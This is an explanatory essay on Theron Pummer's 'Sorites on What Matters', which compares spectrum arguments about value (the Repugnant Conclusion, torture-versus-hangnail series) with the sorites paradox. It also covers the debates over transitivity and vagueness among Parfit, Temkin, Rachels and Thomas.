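# Theron Pummer's "Sorites on What Matters" and Spectrum Arguments about Value

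## What is a spectrum argument, and why does it look like the paradox of the heap?

Theron Pummer, a moral philosopher at the University of St Andrews, published *Sorites on What Matters* in January 2022 as chapter 18 of *Ethics and Existence: The Legacy of Derek Parfit* (Oxford University Press), edited by Jeff McMahan, Tim Campbell, James Goodrich and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Parfit, the Oxford philosopher whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped much of the field, mentored Pummer early in Pummer's career and died before the two could discuss the chapter's main ideas.

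"Sorites on What Matters" is about a type of argument common throughout ethics in Parfit's tradition. Such an argument takes many small steps, each of which looks like an improvement, and ends at a conclusion that many people find repugnant. Pummer calls these spectrum arguments; Parfit and others call them continuum arguments. They resemble the much older sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap, in which someone removes grains of sand from a heap one at a time and seems to prove that a single grain is a heap. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion, and Pummer asks whether we can dismiss spectrum arguments in the same way. He thinks not, and his two main reasons concern what the arguments are about, not their logical form.

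### From very good lives to lives barely worth living

The chapter's main example leads to what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. On this view, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than a population of ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) described the lives in the larger population as painless but drab. Nothing bad happens in them, and the only good things are "muzak and potatoes".

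One way to reach this conclusion is to assume that the better outcome is always the one with the greater total of happiness. Enough drab lives would then make the better outcome, just as a vast heap of bottles with one drop of milk in each could hold the greatest mass of milk. A tempting response is simply to reject that assumption. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, pointed out that we can understand the belief that *no* number of drab lives would be enough, even if we can't really picture such numbers. He also thought we could test a moral principle by what it implies about an imaginary case, even if nobody will ever face the choice.

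The spectrum argument is harder to shake off because it does not start from totals. Pummer gives it three premises:

- *Finite Spectrum*: a finite series of well-being levels, L₁ to Lₖ, runs from a very high level to a very low but still positive one, and any two neighbouring levels differ only slightly.
- *Tradeoffs*: for any number of people n at one positive level, there is some number n⁺ such that n⁺ people at the slightly lower level would be better.
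- *Transitivity*: whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A must also be better than C.

To see how the premises work together, suppose that a life at level 100 is very good and a life at level 1 is barely worth living. Suppose also that a drop of one point counts as slight, and that having ten times as many people always makes up for it.

| Population (illustration) | Well-being of each person | Number of people |
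|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 billion |
| B | 99 | 100 billion |
| C | 98 | 1 trillion |
| … | … | … |
| Z | 1 | 10¹⁰⁹ |

Tradeoffs implies that B is better than A and that C is better than B. Transitivity then implies that C is better than A. D is better than C, so D is also better than A, and so on. After ninety-nine comparisons of neighbours, we reach the Repugnant Conclusion that Z is better than A.

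The argument doesn't depend on the factor of ten. Tradeoffs requires only that *some* number of people is enough at each step, and that number can be far larger at some steps than at others. Pummer used smaller drops in quality of life and larger increases in population in *Population Ethics and Indeterminacy*, an earlier post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog. There, each population has 99.9% of the previous one's quality of life and a hundred times as many people. After about 4,600 steps, quality of life falls to a hundredth of its starting level, and the number of people has over 9,200 digits.

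The argument does need "slight" to have one fixed meaning throughout. Suppose instead that each drop in well-being could be half the size of the one before, so that well-being went from 100 to 99.5, then 99.25, then 99.125, and so on without ever falling below 99. Each population could be better than the one before it, yet the series would never come close to lives barely worth living. Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, argues that Parfit overlooks this in his 2016 version of the argument. The argument needs there to be a single size of drop that a gain in numbers could make up for anywhere in the series. It is not enough that, for each population, there is some drop that a gain in numbers could make up for. Pummer's version includes the stronger claim because Finite Spectrum and Tradeoffs share one definition of "slight". His version is therefore valid, so anyone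 who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

### Large benefits to a few, tiny benefits to many

Some people will reject the first step from A to B because they don't think adding happy people makes the world better. For them, the extra ninety billion lives in B compensate for nothing. Pummer grants that they would reject every step, but we can build a series with the same structure in which no extra people come into existence.

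Take a fixed, unimaginably large population, and suppose that we could give ten of its members fifty more years of good life each. Would it be better to give a hundred of them forty-nine and a half years each? Many people would say so, given that the loss per person is only 1% and ten times as many people gain. Then it would presumably be better still to give a thousand people 1% less than that. If we carry on, always cutting the benefit by 1% and multiplying the recipients by ten, then after 1,700 steps each recipient gets about one extra minute. By Transitivity, a minute each for this enormous crowd is better than fifty years each for ten people. (These figures are an illustration too.)

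This version keeps the same three premises. Finite Spectrum now concerns the size of a benefit, Tradeoffs concerns the exchange between that size and the number of people who get the benefit, and Transitivity is unchanged. The view that it is neutral to create happy people does not help against this version, because everyone involved exists either way.

Pummer works through the version with quality of life and number of people, and holds that most of his claims apply to structurally similar arguments, such as those about tradeoffs between the severity of harms and the number of people harmed, between the intensity and duration of pain, and between pleasure and rational activity. The philosopher Larry Temkin's work has made the version about pain especially influential. In Asgeirsson's account in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, Temkin begins with two years of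 excruciating torture and repeatedly makes the experience a little less intense but twice as long. Each change seems to make things worse. The series ends with something like the mild discomfort of a hangnail, lasting for an extraordinarily long life, yet most of us would still choose the hangnail over the torture.

The same kind of argument can be made about pleasure. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, starts with a few hours of ecstasy, then repeatedly doubles the duration and slightly lowers the intensity, ending with a barely noticeable pleasure that lasts for an immensely long time. The whole series could take place within one life, so it doesn't raise questions about how to weigh one person against another.

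### The ways out

Since the argument is valid, there are four options:

1. Reject Finite Spectrum. On this view no finite series of slight steps connects a very good life to one barely worth living, so at least one gap along the way must be more than slight. Pummer mentions Jacob Nebel and Teruji Thomas as philosophers who have denied the premise.
2. Reject Tradeoffs. Somewhere in the series there is a population, and a slight drop in its well-being, that no number of people could make up for. Parfit took this way out in 2016, when he suggested that the larger of two neighbouring worlds would be at most "imprecisely equally good". Pummer argues that this option leads to what he calls hypersensitivity, where a slight difference of one sort itself makes a radical difference of another sort.
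3. Reject Transitivity. Each population can then be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. Temkin and Stuart Rachels have both argued in this direction.
4. Accept the conclusion. Parfit reports that several people have done so, reluctantly.

None of these is comfortable, which is why the comparison with heaps is so attractive.

### The heap

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the paradox to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The name "sorites" comes from *soros*, Greek for heap. The version Pummer uses has two premises. The *initiation premise* is that ten billion grains of sand make a heap. The *tolerance premise* is that, for any number n, if n grains make a heap, then so do n − 1 grains.

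It follows that 9,999,999,999 grains make a heap, and therefore that 9,999,999,998 grains do too. If we keep removing one grain at a time, the same reasoning implies that a single grain is a heap.

The tolerance premise is convincing because we don't use the word "heap" as though it had an exact boundary. It would be strange to say that a heap was no longer a heap because someone had taken away one grain. The same kind of argument can be made with many other words. Pummer's examples are being hirsute, where we pluck one hair at a time, and being rich, where we take away one penny at a time. Each argument has a series of items whose neighbours differ slightly along a single relevant dimension, a first item that clearly has the property, and a principle that if one item has the property, so does the next. The argument works just as well in reverse. If one grain is not a heap, and adding one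 grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, then a million grains are not a heap either.

The spectrum argument resembles the paradox of the heap. Both proceed by a long series of small changes, and both rely on a general principle about neighbouring cases that seems true wherever we test it. By the end of each, we feel sure that something has gone wrong, but we can't say where. Nobody can name the grain whose removal destroyed the heap, and it is just as hard to name the population at which a slightly lower quality of life stopped being worth the extra people.

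### The sorites analogy

Pummer uses the term *sorites analogy* for the view that spectrum arguments share the relevant structure of sorites arguments, and that *therefore* the correct response to a spectrum argument is structurally analogous to the correct response to a sorites argument. Someone could dispute this inference by agreeing that the two kinds of argument look alike, or even have the same structure, but denying that they call for analogous responses.

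We can hold this view with or without a particular solution to the heap paradox. If we think, for instance, that there is some number n such that n grains make a heap and n − 1 do not, we can infer that there is a corresponding cutoff somewhere in the series of populations. Without choosing a solution, we can still hold that whatever the right one is, a parallel solution will answer the spectrum argument.

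Pummer lists many philosophers who have been drawn to the analogy with the sorites, including James Griffin, Mozaffar Qizilbash, Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore, and Nebel, though he adds that not all of them accept it as he states it. Thomas describes the comparison as a common first reaction to spectrum arguments, and quotes a 2018 paper in which Pummer called it perhaps the most popular objection to them. Pummer set the objection aside quickly in that paper but discusses it at length in the 2022 chapter.

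Much of the analogy's appeal is that it seems to offer a simple solution to a serious problem. Parfit and others have sometimes suggested that spectrum arguments have no plausible solution, so we can only look for the least bad option. One option is to deny that "better than" is transitive, but then we could no longer safely choose between three things by comparing them two at a time. Thomas remarks that giving up transitivity strikes many people as "desperately revisionary", and also notes that Gustaf Arrhenius treats spectrum arguments in population ethics as impossibility theorems that threaten the basic method of moral philosophy.

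The heap paradox doesn't frighten people in this way. Philosophers disagree about its solution, but most expect it to have one, and the most common approach is to deny one of the premises and explain why it seemed true. Meanwhile, people talk about heaps without trouble. If spectrum arguments call for the same treatment, we could, for example, deny Tradeoffs and explain its appeal by whatever makes the tolerance premise so tempting. We would keep Transitivity and the belief that ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones. In the less committed form of the analogy, we could do this without first solving the heap paradox.

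## Do the two kinds of argument share a structure, and does giving up transitivity help?

Parfit thought he could deal with the comparison to heaps in a single note. In a sorites argument, he wrote in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, we assume that each step makes no difference. His own argument would be like that if he had claimed only that each outcome was *not worse* than the one before. But he had claimed that each outcome was *better*. "The objections to Sorites Arguments are therefore irrelevant." (Parfit was defending a more elaborate series than the one from A to Z, with some steps that redistribute well-being from better-off people to worse-off ones. Pummer takes the reply to cover the simpler series too.)

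Pummer accepts that this is a difference but doubts that it's enough. An example from Luke Elson helps to show why. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) considers the argument that someone with £1 is not rich, that one more pound never makes a person rich, and that someone with a million pounds is therefore not rich. This argument is plainly a sorites, even though each person in the series is richer than the one before.

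A sorites depends on a tolerance premise, which has the form "if this item has the property, then so does the next". Pummer points out that the property can be a relation to something else. "If this item is better than some fixed thing, then so is the next item" is as much a tolerance premise as the one about heaps. Elson makes a similar point about a different argument. Although "is comparable with" expresses a relation, "is comparable with Mozart" works just like "is rich".

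Parfit could answer that the argument about riches doesn't *use* the fact that each person is richer than the last, whereas his argument depends on claims of improvement. That seems right, but then the difference lies in which premises the arguments use, and we have to look at those.

### A spectrum argument with a tolerance premise

As Pummer first states it, the spectrum argument has no tolerance premise. Tradeoffs compares each population with its neighbour, and Transitivity links the comparisons. Neither premise alone implies that if one population is better than some fixed population, the next one must be too. Someone might therefore say, as Temkin's work suggests, that the lack of a tolerance premise is the crucial difference from the heap argument.

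Pummer's answer is to build a second argument for the same conclusion, this time with a tolerance premise and without Transitivity. Let X be a population of ten billion people at the very high level L₁. The premises of this *transitivityless spectrum argument* are:

- *Finite Spectrum*: the original premise that a finite series of slight steps leads from L₁ down to a very low positive level.
- *Initiation*: there is some number of people n such that n people at L₁ is better than X.
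- *Tolerance*: for any positive level Lᵢ, the slightly lower positive level Lᵢ₊₁, and any number of people n, if n people at Lᵢ is better than X, then there is some number n⁺ such that n⁺ people at Lᵢ₊₁ is better than X.

Using the numbers from the earlier table, let X be population A. Suppose that a hundred billion people at level 100 would be better than A. By Tolerance, some number of people at level 99 would also be better than A. So would some number at level 98 and, after ninety-nine uses of Tolerance, some number at level 1, which is the Repugnant Conclusion again. We compared every population directly with A, so we didn't need transitivity.

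Pummer argues that anyone who accepts the original premises has to accept the two new ones. In the case of Initiation, it would be absurd to think that enough extra people can make up for a slight loss to everyone, but that no number of extra people would be an improvement when nobody loses anything. Tolerance follows from Tradeoffs and Transitivity:

1. Suppose that n people at Lᵢ is better than X.
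2. By Tradeoffs, there is some number n⁺ such that n⁺ people at Lᵢ₊₁ is better than n people at Lᵢ.
3. By Transitivity, lines 1 and 2 imply that n⁺ people at Lᵢ₊₁ is better than X.
4. So if n people at Lᵢ is better than X, then n⁺ people at Lᵢ₊₁ is better than X.
5. We could have chosen any level and any number of people, so line 4 holds in general. This is Tolerance.

The derivation gives defenders of the sorites analogy what they need. Suppose we should respond to the heap by rejecting its tolerance premise, and should treat the transitivityless argument the same way. Then Tolerance is false. Since Tradeoffs and Transitivity together imply Tolerance, they can't both be true, so anyone who keeps Transitivity must reject Tradeoffs.

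The spectrum argument is more like the heap argument than it may look. Tolerance involves both a level of well-being and a number of people, but the number can be whatever we need at each step, so we could ask of each level whether *some* number of people at that level would be better than X. The answer seems to be yes at level 99 and no at level 1, with small steps in between, much as a collection of sand seems to be a heap at ten billion grains and not at one.

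### Flattening the sand

Pummer considers one more structural difference. In the ordinary heap argument, each collection is *heapier* than the next, and the first is heapier than the last, so these comparisons raise no puzzle. In the spectrum argument, the puzzle remains when we ask which population is *better*, because the first population seems better than the last even though every step seems to be an improvement.

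We can restore the likeness with a heap argument that changes two things at once. Pummer calls it a *multidimensional sorites argument*. Let X now be ten billion grains of sand in a perfect cone. We repeatedly make the sand slightly flatter and add as many grains as we like. The premises correspond one by one to those about populations:

- *Finite Spectrum\**: a finite series of sand distributions, D₁ to Dₖ, runs from a perfect cone to a perfectly flat, thin layer, and each is only slightly flatter than the one before.
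- *Initiation\**: some number of grains with distribution D₁ is heapier than X.
- *Tolerance\**: if some number of grains with one distribution is heapier than X, then some number of grains with the next, slightly flatter distribution is also heapier than X.

It follows that a flat, thin layer with enough grains is heapier than a cone of ten billion grains. Each step seems to make the sand heapier, yet the first collection is obviously heapier than the last.

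At least, each step seems to make it heapier if we find Tolerance\* convincing. Pummer writes, "Truth be told, I am not sure Tolerance\* is very compelling", and finds it far less intuitive than either Tolerance or Tradeoffs. An argument with an unconvincing premise is not much of a paradox, and solving it might teach us little about spectrum arguments. Defenders of the analogy could look for a better example. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, discusses one about baldness, in which a person's hair covers a slightly smaller area at each step but there is much more of it. The series ends with someone who is bald except for one square inch at the back of the head, from which an incredibly dense ponytail grows. The argument implies that this person is not bald.

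Another possible difference is that the sand ends up no longer being a heap, whereas lives barely worth living are still good. Pummer thinks this difference comes from the choice of examples. Some spectrum arguments plausibly lead from something good to something bad, and we could stop flattening the sand while it was still a heap.

Pummer grants for the sake of argument that the two kinds of argument share a structure. Defenders of the analogy have a reply to each structural difference he considers, though he doesn't claim to have shown that no such difference could matter. His own case doesn't depend on any structural difference, because he disputes the step from a shared structure to a shared response.

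There is some independent support for this approach. Elson notes that mathematical induction, a standard method of proof, has a similar form to a sorites without being fallacious. He thinks the likeness means that anyone who defends a sorites-like argument has to explain why it isn't a sorites, but doesn't settle whether it is one. In the 2017 paper, Pummer had already called the transitivityless argument about pain a genuine sorites, but he wasn't convinced that we should reject it in whatever way we reject other sorites arguments. Arguably, nobody who understands the word "bald" could accept the conclusion about the ponytail, but many people who understand "worse than" do accept that enough years of mild discomfort would be worse than two years of torture.

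### Temkin and Rachels against Transitivity

Pummer counts himself among those who "cannot part with" Transitivity, though he doesn't argue for it in the chapter. He works out what such people would have to say about Tradeoffs if they rejected Tolerance. Temkin and Rachels are much more open to giving up Transitivity.

Temkin's case begins with two questions he has put to audiences for many years. The first is whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain, or a slightly less intense pain for two, three or five times as long. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, reports that everyone in an audience of about forty preferred the shorter pain. He also asked them to compare two very long lives. One has fifteen mosquito bites a month and, at some point, two years of excruciating torture, followed by a pill that removes the memory of it. The other has sixteen mosquito bites a month and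 no torture. All but one person chose the life with the extra bites, no matter how long the two lives were. Temkin estimates that over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked give these answers. These informal polls of lecture audiences suggest that both answers are very common, though they can't show whether the answers are right.

The answers conflict if Transitivity is true. A series like the one from torture to a hangnail connects the two lives, and the common answer to the first question implies that each step makes the life worse. Transitivity then implies that the life with the extra bite is worse than the life with the torture, which most people find absurd.

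For years Temkin took this as good reason to think that Transitivity is false. He now thinks those claims were "too strong, and hence misleading". He believes he has shown only that Transitivity and the two common judgements about pain can't all be true, and he finds each of them very hard to give up. He compares himself to a juggler with too many precious, fragile balls, who decides to let one drop and then lunges to save it. Transitivity is hard to give up partly because we rely on it whenever we narrow down a choice, such as which of seven cars to buy, by comparing two options at a time.

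Rachels (1998) goes further and rejects Transitivity outright in his doctoral dissertation, *Hedonic Value*. Temkin credits him with the first spectrum argument against it. One of his two counterexamples is a series of nine headaches that last from five minutes to a day. The other is a series of 26 lives. Life A contains a year of agony, and each later life contains slightly milder pain than the one before, for a hundred times as long, so life Z contains 10⁵⁰ years of pain only slightly worse than being unconscious. Rachels judges that each life is worse than the one before it, but that Z is not worse than A.

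Rachels finds the headaches more persuasive. We have trouble imagining how much badness would build up over 10⁵⁰ years, and he admits he has no argument that our judgement about Z deserves much weight. He thinks the two examples together are enough, because he takes the support for Transitivity to be merely inductive. It has held in the cases we have checked, but good counterexamples could overturn it. In an article from the same year, Rachels (1998) explains the failure by a principle about differences in degree, which says that pains of enormously different intensity differ in *kind*, even if a series of small differences connects them.

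A familiar objection is that someone who thinks X better than Y, Y better than Z, and Z better than X could become a "money pump". Such a person might pay a little to swap X for Z, pay again to swap Z for Y, and pay a third time to get X back. Rachels replies that a rational person who could see all three options would refuse some of these trades. They might keep X even though they knew that Z was better. This saves their money, but it means that a rational person won't always prefer the better thing. (Pummer doesn't rely on this kind of objection either. He thinks that arguments for Transitivity from the threat of exploitation fail.)

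Giving up Transitivity also does not settle which life someone should choose if every life in the series were available. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* offers several possible answers, none of which depends on whether "better than" is transitive.

### The pain spectrum without Transitivity

In his 2017 paper, a direct reply to Temkin, Pummer argues that the judgements Temkin uses against Transitivity face problems even if we don't assume Transitivity.

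Pummer uses the series from torture to a hangnail, in which neighbouring intensities differ barely perceptibly. Here Tradeoffs means that, however long a pain lasts, a slightly milder one would be worse if it lasted long enough. Together, Tradeoffs, Finite Spectrum and Transitivity imply that some number of years with the hangnail would be worse than two years of torture.

Tradeoffs is about how two pains, J and K, compare with each other, where K is slightly milder than J but lasts much longer. Pummer introduces a three-way counterpart about how each compares with a third pain, A. If J is worse than A, then K is also worse than A, provided K lasts long enough. Stated exactly, for any intensities P, Q and R, where Q is slightly below P, and any number of years n, if some number of years at P is worse than n years at R, then some number of years at Q is also worse than n years at R.

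Pummer thinks that anyone who accepts Tradeoffs should accept this counterpart too, a claim he calls *Tradeoffs Consistency*. Tradeoffs is appealing because it seems that a large enough difference in duration can always make up for a slight difference in intensity. It would be strange if extra years could do this when we compared K with J, but no number of them could when we compared J and K with A.

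The counterpart reaches the hangnail conclusion without using Transitivity. Three years of torture are worse than two, so some number of years at the next intensity down is also worse than two years of torture. Repeating this step down to the hangnail, we conclude that some number of years with a hangnail is worse than two years of torture.

Someone might give up Transitivity to keep both Tradeoffs and the belief that no amount of hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture. We can go down the list of pain intensities and ask this person, for each one, whether any duration at that intensity would be worse than two years of torture. They must say yes at the top and no at the bottom. If every question has a yes-or-no answer, the answer must change between two neighbouring intensities. Enough years at the higher intensity would then be worse than the torture, but not even a trillion years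 at the lower one would be, though the two feel almost the same. People accept Tradeoffs because they don't believe that slight differences in intensity can matter this much, so giving up Transitivity hasn't removed the problem.

Pummer concludes that the pain spectrum gives us at most weak reason to reject Transitivity. Temkin needs us to accept three claims together: Finite Spectrum, Tradeoffs, and that no amount of hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture. Each is plausible by itself, but together they conflict with Tradeoffs Consistency and with the nearly undeniable claim that anyone who accepts Tradeoffs should think a long enough period of torture worse than two years of it. Pummer finds these two claims significantly better supported than Temkin's three. So even if we set Transitivity aside, we don't have strong reason overall to accept Temkin's three claims. Since there is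 strong reason to accept Transitivity, he thinks we should keep it.

This depends on a judgement about relative plausibility that some people won't share. Pummer allows that someone could find Temkin's three claims more plausible than the two that conflict with them. Such a person would still have reason to reject Transitivity, but a weaker one than if nothing counted against those three claims.

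Pummer also thinks that the popularity of the sorites objection supports him, although he is inclined to agree with Temkin that the original argument isn't a sorites. He suggests that people who raise the objection may sense that anyone who accepts the original argument is committed to the version without transitivity, which is a sorites. But they might also raise it simply because the original argument, like a sorites, has many small steps.

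### Does the reply assume what it sets aside?

An obvious worry is that Tradeoffs Consistency seems plausible only because we already believe Transitivity, which implies that K must be worse than A whenever J is worse than A and K is worse still. Pummer agrees that Transitivity implies Tradeoffs Consistency, and that his argument would fail if there were no other reason to believe Tradeoffs Consistency. But he points out that Tradeoffs Consistency doesn't imply Transitivity. It covers only cases in which K is slightly milder and much longer than J, where the inference seems especially hard to deny. He also thinks the two principles appeal to us in different ways, because Tradeoffs Consistency has a "treat like cases alike" feel that Transitivity lacks.

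The logical point alone gives Pummer little support, because a narrow principle can owe all its appeal to a broader one that it doesn't imply. His argument depends mostly on the thought about like cases, which does seem to have some force of its own. Pummer considers a way in which the cases might not be alike. If the difference between J and K were too small to perceive, and imperceptible differences didn't matter, then the extra years would have nothing to make up for when we compared J with K, but they might when we compared each of them with A. He rules this out by making every difference in the series perceptible.

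Someone still unconvinced could look to Nebel's (2017) defence of Transitivity in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, which doesn't use Tradeoffs Consistency. Nebel constructs spectrums that combine good and bad experiences. He argues that opponents of Transitivity would have to say that something good is worse than something that isn't good, which he thinks is impossible.

A different objection starts from Temkin's own account of why Transitivity might fail. On what Temkin calls the *Internal Aspects View*, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. We could in principle give each outcome a score, with better outcomes scoring higher, and Transitivity would hold because "higher than" is transitive for numbers. On the *Essentially Comparative View*, the factors that matter can depend on what the outcome is compared with. It seems right to multiply intensity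 by duration when two pains are nearly the same in intensity, but most people don't do this when comparing torture with a mosquito bite. If it is legitimate to treat duration differently in different comparisons, extra years could make K worse than J without making K worse than A, and Tradeoffs Consistency loses much of its appeal.

Pummer replies that this would prove too much for Temkin. Temkin finds the Essentially Comparative View plausible, but he also finds Transitivity plausible. If he didn't, he would see no paradox and would just reject Transitivity. Pummer says that a person can likewise find both the Essentially Comparative View and Tradeoffs Consistency plausible.

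This is a good answer to Temkin but a weaker one to Rachels, who has already decided against Transitivity and has a reason to treat the comparison with A differently. If very different pains differ in kind, duration might matter a lot when comparing neighbouring pains but not at all when comparing a hangnail with torture. An opponent of Transitivity also doesn't need the Essentially Comparative View. Muñoz (2022) argues in *Sources of transitivity* that Transitivity can fail even if values never change with context, as long as they have several dimensions that don't simply add up.

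Even so, Rachels faces the same list of questions about intensities. If no duration of hangnail pain is worse than the torture, but three years of torture is, then the difference in kind must start to matter somewhere between those two intensities. He can avoid naming a pair of neighbouring intensities where this happens only if some of the questions have no definite answer.

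## Can vagueness explain the puzzle away?

We aren't much troubled when a question about sand has no definite answer. If someone asked whether four hundred grains make a heap, we could say "sort of" and feel that we had left nothing out. Pummer thinks this relaxed attitude is often right about heaps but that we can't take it toward populations, even if the arguments about heaps and populations have exactly the same structure. He calls this difference in subject matter a *content-based disanalogy*. The idea comes from Parfit's work on personal identity.

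### From Derek to Greta

Parfit was a *reductionist* about personal identity. He thought the fact that someone today is the same person as someone last year just consists in other facts, such as how far the two are psychologically and physically continuous. Reductionism about people is controversial, but most of us are reductionists about countries. Whether a country is still the same one after a revolution just consists in facts about things like its territory, members, culture and government. If we knew all of those facts, there would be nothing more to discover about whether it was the same country.

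In Pummer's retelling of one of Parfit's thought experiments, Derek walks into an operating room at 9:12 and someone walks out at 9:13. During that minute, a scientist can flip any number of a hundred switches. Each extra switch she flips slightly weakens the psychological and physical connections between Derek and the person who walks out. If she flips one switch, that person is Derek, but if she flips all hundred, it is somebody else, Greta.

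Suppose the scientist flips fifty switches. According to reductionism, the person who walks out is Derek only if the connections are strong enough. If we can't say exactly how strong that is, then for some numbers of switches the question "Is this Derek?" has no yes-or-no answer. Parfit didn't find this deeply puzzling. After fifty switches, the connections hold to some precise degree, and that is the only possible outcome. "This is Derek" and "this is not Derek" are just two ways of describing it. We could also stipulate that Derek survives up to 47 switches. The 48th would then make the difference between Derek and someone else, but only because we had chosen to draw the line there.

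Many people find this absurd when they apply it to themselves. Someone about to have surgery would want to know whether they were going to survive, and wouldn't be satisfied to hear that the answer depended on how we use a word. But Pummer needs only the general lesson that borderline cases are fairly unpuzzling wherever having a property just consists in having enough of something else, and that could be true even if Parfit is wrong about people.

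### Heaps and consciousness

Heaps seem to fit this description. If the shape of the sand is fixed, whether it is a heap can just consist in whether there are enough grains. For some numbers of grains there is no yes-or-no answer, but we aren't missing any fact about the sand. The same goes for being rich and being hairy. Pummer calls this response only "relatively" sanguine because it might still be implausible, even if it is the least implausible solution we have.

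Consciousness seems different. If an anaesthetist puts a patient under very gradually, we may be unable to say when the patient stops being conscious. But at each moment, it seems, either there is something it is like to be the patient or there isn't. So "conscious" and "not conscious" seem to describe different outcomes, rather than the same outcome in different words.

We can nevertheless build an ordinary sorites about the patient, with tiny increases in the dose instead of grains of sand. If the easy response works for the heap but not for the patient, then two arguments can share a structure and need different responses. Pummer thinks this casts doubt on the reasoning behind the sorites analogy even before we consider populations. Some philosophers think consciousness has borderline cases, and they could resist the example. But Pummer claims only that the easy response is much more controversial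 for consciousness than for heaps.

### "Heapier than X" and "better than X"

Pummer's most important comparison is between the series of flatter and flatter shapes of sand and the series of larger and worse-off populations. For each shape, we ask whether any number of grains in that shape would be heapier than X, a perfect cone of ten billion grains. The answer seems to be yes for shapes close to a cone and no for a flat, thin layer. Pummer thinks the answer can just consist in whether the shape is close enough to a cone. So for some shapes in between, "heapier than X" and "not heapier than X" are two descriptions of the same sand. We could stipulate a minimum steepness, and it wouldn't be very puzzling that one shape met it and a slightly flatter one didn't.

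We can ask the same question about populations. Would some number of people at a given level of well-being be better than X, the original ten billion? The answer is yes only if the level is close enough to the top. But Pummer denies that the answer can just *consist in* this closeness. "Better than X" and "not better than X" are two different ways for things to be, though "not better" covers several possibilities, including being worse, equally good or incomparable. Even if we stipulated that level 60 was close enough and level 59 was not, it would be just as puzzling that some number of people at level 60 would be better than X, while no number at level 59 would be.

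Pummer denies only that this particular fact about betterness consists in the size of this particular gap. He says his claim doesn't imply that evaluative properties are irreducible to other properties, so someone who thinks that goodness is ultimately a natural property could agree with him.

Pummer also leaves room for indeterminacy about value. It may be settled that there either will or won't be a sea battle tomorrow, but not yet settled which. The two possibilities are different futures. Pummer allows that the question "Would any number of people at this level be better than X?" could likewise have a yes-or-no answer, though it is indeterminate which. He finds this far more puzzling than a borderline heap, where there is only one way for the sand to be and two equally good ways to describe it.

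Philosophers often call the sea battle's kind of indeterminacy *metaphysical*, because it is in the world, and the kind that comes from our words *semantic*.

### A spectrum argument that vagueness solves

Thomas is much more hopeful about vagueness. On what he calls the *vagueness view* of a spectrum argument, a relation such as "better than" is vague in a way that explains why the premises seem true even though the argument fails. In his article, published online in 2021 and in print in 2022, he mainly answers objections from Rachels, Parfit and Temkin. He cites Pummer's 2018 paper about the pain spectrum only in a footnote, and he doesn't discuss the chapter or its contrast between heapiness and betterness.

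Thomas wants to show that vagueness is clearly the right diagnosis of at least one spectrum argument. He starts with a series of pleasure intensities that runs in tiny steps from ecstatic to barely noticeable. We can construct an obvious sorites argument from this series: the top intensity is ecstatic, and if one intensity is ecstatic then so is the next one down, so a barely noticeable pleasure is ecstatic.

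He then defines a new relation. One pleasure *outdoes* another exactly when it contains at least as much ecstatic time and its intensity adds up to more over its whole length. "Outdoes" is transitive, and we can use it to build a spectrum argument. The main premise, which resembles Tradeoffs, is that for any pleasure at one intensity, some pleasure at the next intensity down outdoes it. This seems true, because a pleasure that is only slightly less intense can last much longer.

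To see what the premise amounts to, let P be an hour of pleasure at intensity 60 and Q two hours at intensity 59. (The numbers are an illustration.) Q's total is 118 and P's is 60, so Q outdoes P provided that it contains at least as much ecstatic time. There are three cases:

1. Both intensities are ecstatic. Q has two hours of ecstasy and P has one, so Q outdoes P.
2. Neither intensity is ecstatic. Both pleasures have zero hours of ecstasy, so Q has at least as much as P and outdoes it.
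3. Intensity 60 is ecstatic and intensity 59 is not. P has an hour of ecstasy and Q has none, so Q wouldn't outdo P even if it lasted a million years.

The premise about outdoing therefore fails at a step exactly when one intensity is ecstatic and the next is not. The sorites premise about "ecstatic" fails at the same step, so the two premises are equivalent. The conclusions match too, since a barely noticeable pleasure could outdo every pleasure at the top intensity only if barely noticeable pleasures were ecstatic or the top intensity wasn't. Whatever solves the sorites must also solve this spectrum argument, and Thomas takes the solution to involve the vagueness of "ecstatic".

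### A cutoff with no determinate place

Thomas uses *supervaluationism* to show how such a solution might work. We can make a vague word precise in many ways, and some of these *precisifications* are admissible, meaning they fit with how we use the word. A statement is true if it is true on every admissible precisification, false if it is false on every one, and indeterminate otherwise.

Suppose there are 200 admissible precisifications of "ecstatic", each putting the boundary between a different pair of neighbouring intensities. On every precisification there is a last ecstatic intensity, so it is true that there is a cutoff. But there is no pair that the cutoff falls between on *every* precisification, so it is not true of any particular pair that the cutoff falls there.

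This also helps explain why the sorites premise is so tempting. For any one step, the claim that it doesn't take us from ecstatic to not ecstatic is true on at least 199 of the 200 precisifications. Thomas calls such claims *nearly true*. They may be hard to tell apart from claims that are simply true, and they are fairly safe to reason with in small numbers. If we rely on ten of them, our conclusion will be true on at least 190 precisifications, but if we rely on two hundred, it may be true on none.

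Thomas points out that we could say the same about "better than". Each step in the original spectrum would be true or nearly true, but the long chain of steps would lead us to a false conclusion. This could even help people who reject Tradeoffs for other reasons. Some philosophers think that two neighbours in the series may be merely "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Being on a par doesn't explain why the second one seemed *better*, but it could have seemed so because it is nearly true that it is better.

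Temkin objects that a sorites moves steadily away from the property in question, whereas a spectrum argument starts with something better than the starting point and moves through better and better things to something that isn't better than the starting point. Thomas replies that the steps only *seem* to be improvements, and that a different kind of movement matters. Along the series, the pleasures could be better than the first one on fewer and fewer precisifications, without becoming determinately worse than their neighbours.

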